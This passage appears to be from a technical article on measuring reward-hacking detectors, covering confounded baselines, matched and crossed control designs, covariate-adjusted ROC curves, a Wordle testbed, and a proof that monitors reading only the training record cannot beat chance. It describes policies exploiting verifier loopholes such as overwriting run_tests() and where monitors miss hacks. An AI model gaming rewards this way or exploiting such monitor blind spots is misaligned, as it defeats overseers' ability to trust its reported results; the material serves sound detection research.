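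The researchers left these records out of the comparison because including them "would penalise the judge for doing its job". That is reasonable for agents that tried to hack and failed, but less convincing for agents that received the instruction and solved the task legitimately. This second group makes up almost half of the instructed non-hacks in the full dataset. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether the judge was detecting failed hacks or reacting to the instruction.

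The cleaned dataset still has a confound in its wording. A language model rewrote the commentary in the hacks but not in the other records, so a trained classifier could learn to recognize the rewriter's style. A classifier trained only on commands and terminal output had an AUROC of 0.76, far below the full version's 0.947. Commentary may provide evidence of hacking, but the experiment cannot separate that evidence from the effects of the instruction and the rewriting.

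Even the instructed, legitimate solutions in Terminal Wrench come from a different mix of models than the hacks do. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the 1,216 legitimate solutions (84%) but only 1,119 of the 3,632 hacks (31%). A detector that flagged every record from the other two models would catch 69% of the hacks and flag 16% of the legitimate solutions, for an AUROC of 0.77. Comparing only records from the same model would remove this clue.

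Baselines made up only of successful runs also leave out honest failures, which a monitor will often encounter in use. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish hacks from honest failures. With every prompt change, the small monitors either caught more hacks but flagged more honest failures, or stopped raising false alarms but missed most hacks. Yet these monitors raised false alarms on honest successes nearly as often as on honest failures. Honest failures are therefore important to include, but including them will not necessarily raise the FPR.

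### Healthy controls in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A diagnostic test may look very accurate when researchers compare patients with an established disease to a separate group of healthy people. In practice, doctors use the test on people with similar symptoms, only some of whom have the disease.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 218 evaluations of medical tests from 184 studies. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

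[TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

Evaluations with a separate control group had odds ratios three times as high as evaluations of the same tests in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the odds ratio can correspond to a much smaller increase in the share of correct results. For example, a test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has an odds ratio of 16, while a test with a TPR of about 87% and an FPR of about 13% has an odds ratio of 48. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the studies may have contributed.

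Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that unusually sick patients raise the measured TPR, while unusually healthy controls lower the measured FPR. They warn that the same design can make medical AI systems look better than they are, because it leaves out conditions that resemble the disease. For hacking detectors, an agent that announces its exploit corresponds to an unusually sick patient, and a model trained on unrelated data corresponds to an unusually healthy control.

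Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describes this separate recruitment as having two "gates", one for people with the disease and one for people without it. A single-gate study recruits people before anyone knows which group they belong to. The nearest equivalent for a response-level detector is to collect all of a policy's responses to the same tasks, then label them as hacks or honest work.

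Lijmer and colleagues also found that odds ratios were inflated by a factor of 2.2 in studies that used different reference tests to check positive and negative results. Detector researchers create a similar bias when they carefully review flagged responses but accept the original labels of the rest. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that separate control groups and uneven checking both affect measured accuracy. The biases it examined generally affected the TPR more than the FPR, so researchers may need to choose positive cases as carefully as controls.

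## Matched controls and other corrections for confounding

Researchers can reduce confounding when they choose which runs to compare, when they test the detector, or when they compute the ROC curve. Every method has a cost:

| Method | What it helps to rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match controls on drift or reward | The detector responds only to the matched quantity | Some hacking runs have no match |
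| Cross the presence of the loophole with its reward | The detector responds to the loophole's wording or to training in general | Four sets of runs instead of two |
| Score trivial detectors on the same runs | A simple statistic would work as well | Little computing, but small samples can mislead |
| Hold out whole loopholes and environments | The detector recognizes one environment | Researchers must build many loopholes |
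| Adjust the ROC curve for a covariate (a measured background quantity) | The detector benefits from a measured difference between groups | Both groups must cover the same range |

### Matching on drift or reward

A matched control is a non-hacking run or policy with a similar value of a chosen quantity to the hacking one. Suppose a hackable run has a KL divergence of 12 at step 150, and its control reaches 12 only at step 320. Comparing those two checkpoints removes any advantage a detector would gain from KL divergence alone.

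Researchers should choose the matches before looking at the detector's scores. In a review of matching methods, Stuart separates the design of a study, which uses only background information, from the later analysis of outcomes. For a detector, the design would state how close two KL divergences must be to count as a match.

Drift matching matters most for detectors that measure distance from the starting policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes one that measures how far each response lies from the starting model's responses in a reward model's internal space, allowing for the normal spread of those responses. A chi-squared test then flags the outliers. Hacked responses consistently appeared as outliers, but honest training may also move responses away from the starting distribution. Controls with similar drift would show how often honest training produces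 outliers.

Two policies with equal KL divergence can still differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that KL divergence combines all changes into one number, whatever their meaning. One policy may have learned to solve problems and the other to repeat an exploit, and they may also differ in length or entropy. The two checkpoints in the example are also 170 training steps apart, so matching on drift has created a difference in training time.

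Matching by step number would also be unreliable, because repeated runs develop at different speeds. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset of hacking in five other runs of the same recipe, with an average error of 23.5%. Matching each run's checkpoints individually is safer.

Matching on reward causes a different problem, because a control policy can earn the same reward as a hacking policy only by doing the tasks well. The quality of their work will therefore differ greatly. A detector that responds to poor work would separate the two policies, but it would also flag honest failures.

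Sometimes no matching control exists. CTSpedia, a reference site on clinical research, gives the example of a tuberculosis study in which neighborhood is a confound. If nobody in the control group lives in a patient's neighborhood, no adjustment technique can correct for it. Likewise, if every hackable run drifts further than every control, the data can't show how the detector scores honest policies that have drifted that far. Training the controls for longer might help by increasing their drift.

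### Crossing the loophole with its reward

In the LeetCode environment, the no-loophole runs had a different grader and also lacked the phrase about run_tests(). A crossed design would vary the two separately. The average detector scores below are invented:

| | Overwriting run_tests() earns reward | Overwriting run_tests() earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions run_tests() | 0.70 | 0.40 |
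| Prompt does not mention it | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The top left and bottom right cells differ by 0.45. But the phrase raises the score by 0.15 even when the exploit earns nothing, so the difference is only 0.30 when both prompts contain the phrase. A policy could still discover the exploit in the bottom left cell, so researchers would need to check its responses for hacking before using that cell as a control.

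Lyu and colleagues ran three of the four cells of a similar design on hard problems. Policies exploited the judge only in the cell that combined planted hacking patterns with judges those patterns could fool. The main runs did not include an unplanted policy trained with xVerify. Such a run would show how a detector scores ordinary training on those problems.

The researchers also crossed judges with problem difficulty, which gave 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If difficulty had no effect, each of those seven would be equally likely to go either way, and all seven would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%. But all the runs with planted patterns shared three starting policies,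 so the pairs were not fully independent.

The main drawback of a crossed design is the computing time it needs. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, took around 9,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 28 hours per run. Ten seeds in each of four cells would take roughly 1,100 hours at that rate.

Their work also suggests a way to separate the effects of hacking from those of training time. They simulated many orderings of the same training problems and found some that let the policy train 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant. A researcher could train one hackable run with an ordering that leads to early hacking and another with one that delays it. At a step between the two onsets, both runs would have the same loophole and the same amount of training, but hacking would dominate only one. The order of the problems would still differ, so each ordering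 would also need a control run.

### Scoring trivial detectors

Researchers usually already log KL divergence, response length and average reward, so they can treat each one as a detector and compute its AUROC on the same runs. A complicated detector should outperform these baselines. The step number is another useful baseline when the groups come from different stages of training.

In *IR³* (2026), response length alone scored 0.79 at detecting hacks that exploit a preference for long answers, but it failed on other kinds of hacking. The paper's detector, which reconstructs the reward a policy has learned to pursue, worked on all of them. Testing only the length exploit would have made the two methods much harder to distinguish. The baseline result from Wang, Pham and colleagues is more reassuring, because a simple linear classifier stayed near 50% throughout training and so could not easily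 separate the hacks in their data.

A small trained model can serve as a stronger baseline. The classifier in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* has 14 million parameters and costs about 10,000 times less per record than the language-model judge it matches on AUROC. It missed 23% of hacks in a test with paraphrased reasoning, but an expensive judge that doesn't outperform it on ordinary records may still not be worth the cost.

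Trivial detectors can score well by luck when there are few runs. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, because the researcher can reverse the scores. But with five hackable and five control runs, a useless statistic would have an average AUROC of about 0.65 if the researcher always chose the better direction. Trying several statistics and reporting the best would raise the average further. It is better to fix the direction in advance, for example by deciding that higher KL divergence means hacking.

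These baselines should also be scored on the unmatched runs. Matching on KL divergence forces the AUROC of KL divergence toward 0.5, so any detector would seem much better by comparison. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect with simulated data and data on critically ill patients. Matching made a biomarker look less accurate on its own and exaggerated its improvement over known risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. In some examples, it reversed the ranking of two biomarkers.

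If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and KL divergence has an AUROC of 0.88, the detector may be measuring drift, or it may be responding to a separate signal that works about as well. Covariate adjustment can help distinguish these two cases.

### Holding out loopholes and environments

A detector trained and tested on the same loophole may have learned that loophole's keywords. Holding out random responses does not solve this, because the same exploit appears on both sides of the split. The test set should contain loopholes absent from the training data, preferably in a different environment.

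Quan and colleagues guarded against a related leak in RH-Detect. Several of their sources use the same prompt for a hack and a clean response, so a random split could put identical prompts in the training and test sets. When they held out each source in turn, they therefore checked that no prompt appeared in both sets.

The four strongest detectors with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use than on the other sources. Their TPRs were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower at the same threshold. The researchers note that the sources also differ in task, length, type of hack and method of labeling. The comparison therefore shows that performance does not carry over well between sources, but it cannot isolate the cause.

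*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* has records from only three agent models and does not test generalization to others. To check whether a detector works on an unfamiliar model's style, one can train it on two of the agents and test it on the third, just as one can hold out a loophole from training.

Holding out environments does not remove a confound that they all share. If hackable runs drift more than controls in every environment, a detector that responds only to drift will pass every held-out test.

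### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Matching discards runs, but a covariate-adjusted ROC curve can keep most of them. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, compare each positive case only with controls that have the same covariate value. For a detector and policy drift, the steps are:

1. Divide the hackable and control runs into groups with similar drift.
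2. For each hacking run, find the share of control runs in its group that it outscores, counting ties as half. This is its percentile value.
3. For each false positive rate *f*, find the share of hacking runs whose percentile value is at least 1 − *f*.
4. Plot those shares against *f*.

The area under this curve is the average percentile, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hacking run outscores a randomly chosen control run with the same drift.

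Take six control runs, of which four have low drift and scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two have high drift and scores of 6 and 8. Six hacking runs have these scores:

| Drift of hacking run | Score | Share of all controls outscored | Share of controls with the same drift outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| Low | 5 | 4/6 | 4/4 |
| High | 5.5 | 4/6 | 0/2 |
| High | 7 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
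| High | 7.5 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 9 | 6/6 | 2/2 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The ordinary AUROC is 0.75 and the adjusted one is 0.625. Much of the difference comes from the run that scored 5.5, which outscores all four low-drift controls but neither of the high-drift ones. For the detector in the previous section that responded only to drift, the same procedure reduces the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.5.

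The AUROC is 0.875 at low drift and 0.5 at high drift, a difference that the adjusted figure doesn't show. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, show that when accuracy varies in this way, the adjusted curve is a weighted average of the curves at each level. Here each level's weight is its share of the hacking runs, and four of the six hacking runs have high drift. When the levels differ this much, it makes sense to report each one separately.

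The adjusted curve describes a monitor that uses a separate threshold for each drift level, set to give the same FPR at every level. Using such a monitor would require measuring drift during training and having enough controls to set each threshold.

Even perfectly matched data need this adjustment. Suppose two low-drift controls score 1 and 2, two low-drift hacking runs score 3 and 4, two high-drift controls score 6 and 7, and two high-drift hacking runs score 8 and 9. The controls and hacking runs have the same mix of drift levels. The ordinary AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75, because the low-drift hacking runs score below the high-drift controls. The adjusted AUROC is 1 because the detector ranks every run correctly within each drift level. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, therefore call adjustment for the matching covariates essential.

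For a continuous covariate, Janes, Longton and Pepe fit a model to the controls alone. Suppose control scores are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 + 0.03 × KL divergence and a standard deviation of 0.10. At a KL divergence of 10, the expected control score is 0.40, so a hacking run that scores 0.60 outscores about 98% of comparable controls. At a KL divergence of 20, the expected control score is 0.70, so a hacking run with the same score outscores only about 16%. If no control has a KL divergence above 12, the 16% figure depends entirely on the assumption that the linear trend continues beyond that point.

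Uncertainty estimates for adjusted AUROCs must also account for dependence between cases. Janes, Longton and Pepe compared two hearing tests for newborns, adjusting for age and gender, and resampled children instead of ears because results from the same child's two ears are related. The adjusted AUROCs were 0.629 and 0.601, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. For detectors, the equivalent is to resample whole runs and refit the adjustment each time.

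### Covariates that hacking changes

Adjustment can remove real evidence if hacking itself changes the covariate. Suppose an exploit is so short that 90% of hacked responses are brief, compared with 10% of honest ones. A detector that flags brief responses catches 90% of the hacks in that environment and has an AUROC of 0.90. After adjustment for length, its AUROC falls to 0.5, because it can't distinguish two responses of the same length.

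The unadjusted AUROC measures how well the detector separates these particular groups, while the adjusted AUROC shows whether it detects anything beyond length. The adjusted figure may therefore be the better guide to how the detector will perform in other environments.

It is usually safe to adjust for quantities fixed before hacking begins, such as the starting policy, prompt wording and task difficulty. Adjusting for drift, reward, length or entropy is not usually safe, because hacking can change them. Researchers should report the AUROC with and without adjustment for these quantities. They can also measure them shortly before hacking begins, when exploits have had less time to affect them.

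### A matched control in Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a blog post from August 2026, describes an unusually explicit attempt to match a hacking policy with a benign one. The goal is to learn whether records of an existing policy's games can reveal that a new policy is hacking. The policies are versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and play Wordle with 156 possible words and at most six guesses.

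In Wordle, a green tile marks a correct letter in the correct place, and a yellow tile marks one in the wrong place. The flawed proxy reward gives more for yellow tiles than for green ones. The gold reward, which the post calls "graded truth", is higher for games solved in fewer guesses.

The author checked the proxy before using it. An honest policy, called A, had to score at least 1.5 times as much as random play, and the proxy's correlation with the gold reward had to be at least 0.30. The chosen proxy passed with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67, while a version that rewarded only yellow tiles failed.

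A trained policy counted as a hacker only if it earned more proxy reward and less gold reward than the common starting policy. In the final comparison, every policy played the same 200 secret words. An earlier test had given different policies different words, and one candidate seemed to lower the gold reward by 0.051. Two repetitions with identical words gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the candidate's certification.

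Seven attempts to produce a hacker with reinforcement learning failed. In one, the policy began prolonging its games to collect yellow tiles but had stopped by the end of training. The author instead fine-tuned models on games from a scripted player that pursued the proxy. One of the resulting hackers, HL5, would have looked like an improvement by solve rate alone, which was 64.5% compared with 53.0% for the starting policy, but its gold reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

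The author then recorded 2,000 games by policy A, with 15% random exploration, and calculated how well they represented each new policy. Each game receives an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of making those guesses divided by the recording policy's probability. The ratios multiply over the game, so a policy that is twice as likely to make each of five guesses gives the game a weight of 32. The effective sample size (ESS), as a share of the *N* games, is usually

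ESS = (sum of weights)² / (*N* × sum of squared weights)

It is 1 if all weights are equal and close to zero if a few games carry almost all the weight. The author set 0.05 in advance as the lowest ESS at which to trust estimates from the records:

| Policy | ESS | Share of guesses that A would almost never make |
|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, no hacking at the end | 0.48 | 0.02 |
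| Worse on both rewards | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Higher proxy reward, gold reward unchanged (withdrawn) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three certified hackers | 0.00 each | 0.15–0.16 |

An alarm set at ESS below 0.05 would catch all three hackers, but also flag the benign improver and the withdrawn candidate. ESS measures distance from policy A, and the improver had also moved far from A by learning to play much better. If benign drift had been the only control, ESS would have looked like a perfect detector.

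The share of guesses that A would almost never make separates the hackers from all five other policies. But the author noticed this after seeing the results and treats it as a candidate signal. It could miss a hacker that uses guesses that A might also make, or flag an honest policy that often guesses unusual words, and the author did not build either kind of policy.

To separate hacking from distance, the author looked for benign policies with importance-weight variance similar to each hacker's. A match required a variance ratio between 0.5 and 2.0 and a solve rate of at least 85% of A's. To search for matches, the author changed the benign drift policy's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more or less random.

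Two of the three hackers had no acceptable match. For the most destructive one, a temperature of 2.0 to 2.2 gave the right variance, but the control solved only 24% to 28% of games. For a milder version, even a temperature of 2.6 did not produce a match. The third, HL5, had a match at a temperature of 0.8, with a variance ratio of 0.84. That control solved 69% of games and had a gold reward of 0.347, compared with 0.256 for A.

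The author divided the 2,000 games into 20 subsets and compared six diagnostics for HL5 and its matched control. To pass, a diagnostic had to separate the two policies and also track the reward-truth gap, which is the estimated proxy reward minus the estimated gold reward. The size of its correlation with that gap had to exceed the size of its correlation with weight variance by at least 0.15. This rule was set before the results were known:

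| Diagnostic | AUROC between the pair, either direction | Correlation with gap | Correlation with variance | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the weights | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Weight held by the top 1% of games | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy reward | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
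| Variance of the weights | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The correlations are absolute values. None of the six diagnostics passed, because none tracked the reward-truth gap closely enough. Several did separate HL5 from the benign control, three of them perfectly. The estimated proxy reward also tended to be higher for HL5, while the largest weight and the variance tended to be higher for the benign control.

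The perfect AUROCs are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from 20 subsets of one set of games, with one hacker and one control. They show a consistent difference between these two policies, but that difference might not appear with another hacker or control.

The match was also incomplete, because two policies with the same variance can have different ESS if their average weights differ. ESS equals *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²), where *m* is the average weight and *s*² is the variance. In theory the average weight is 1, but it can fall far below that in a sample if hardly any recorded games resemble the new policy. ESS may have separated the pair because HL5 was still further from A by this measure.

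The test was harsh in places. The last two diagnostics could have passed only with a correlation above 1, which is impossible. ESS had a correlation of 0.44 across 20 subsets, missing the threshold by only 0.06, and the standard error is nearly 0.2. However, the author warns that the gap for HL5 was estimated with the same unstable weights that produced the near-zero ESS, which might have created part of the correlation.

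The study used a model with half a billion parameters, one flawed proxy, and a single seed for these comparisons. Its hacking policies learned the exploit from a scripted player instead of discovering it themselves, and its matched control differed from the drift policy only in temperature. The results therefore clearly show why distance needs a control, but they are weak evidence about detectors for larger models.

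### The limits of the training record

Better controls can't help a monitor that reads only the training record. This record includes every prompt, response and reward, and even the model's parameters and gradients, but no other evidence of correctness. The proof of Proposition 4.1 in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin, shows that such a monitor can't beat random guessing. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic verifier, which accepts or rejects each response.

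The proof compares two assignments of correctness, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are hacks. The verifier, prompts, starting policy and training algorithm are the same in both cases, and the argument follows the two runs step by step:

1. Both runs start with the same policy and use the same random choices, so their records agree at the start.
2. If the records agree up to some step, both runs choose the same prompt and write the same response.
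3. The verifier gives the same reward in both runs, because its verdict doesn't depend on the true correctness. The updates are therefore identical, and the records still agree after the step.
4. The records agree throughout training, so a monitor that reads only the record makes the same decision in both cases.

Averaging over the random choices gives

P(alarm when hacks exist) = P(alarm when no hacks exist)

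The detection and false-alarm rates are equal at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal. A longer record doesn't help, and neither does adjusting for drift, because drift is calculated from the record.

A related proof covers a monitor that knows hacks exist and only has to identify them. The researchers start with one assignment of correct and incorrect labels, then swap the labels of all accepted responses. The record stays the same, so any prediction about a given response is right under one assignment and wrong under the other. The monitor's error rate is therefore at least 50% under one of them.

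This result is consistent with the high AUROCs that detectors achieve with control runs. Patching a loophole changes the verifier, so hackable and patched runs can produce different records, and a detector can learn the difference. The proposition applies when the verifier is the same and only the unknown truth differs, as when someone monitors a new environment without knowing whether it has a loophole.

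Limiting drift gives only partial protection. If *K* is the KL divergence from a reference policy, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(*K*/2). This bound is 10 percentage points when *K* is 0.02, but 100 points when *K* is 2, which rules out nothing. The bound is the same for increases and decreases in hacking.

One remedy is to audit some accepted responses by obtaining trusted labels of their correctness, for example from a gold checker. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are hacks, the same chance requires 299 audits. The audits must also be accurate. If an auditor wrongly marks 1% of correct responses as hacks, 59 audits of a policy that never hacks have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

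Moya, Thornley and Lin also used audits to correct training. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but an incorrect beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited accepted responses and adjusted the training updates to discourage the hacks they found, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of accepted responses still gave 95.2% correct.

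The other way to correct for confounding is to use prior knowledge that links a response's content to its correctness. Wang, Hao and colleagues hid the clean judge, the injected bonuses and the onset labels from their detectors, but their own agent had tools that searched the training log for signs of known shortcuts. If we know that self-praise does not make an answer better, we can rule out the possibility that every highly rewarded, self-praising answer deserves its score. TRACE, the detector of Wang, Joshi and colleagues, instead relies on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task.

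These assumptions can fail, for example when an honest solution needs very little reasoning. Researchers can check them by auditing random samples of flagged and unflagged responses.
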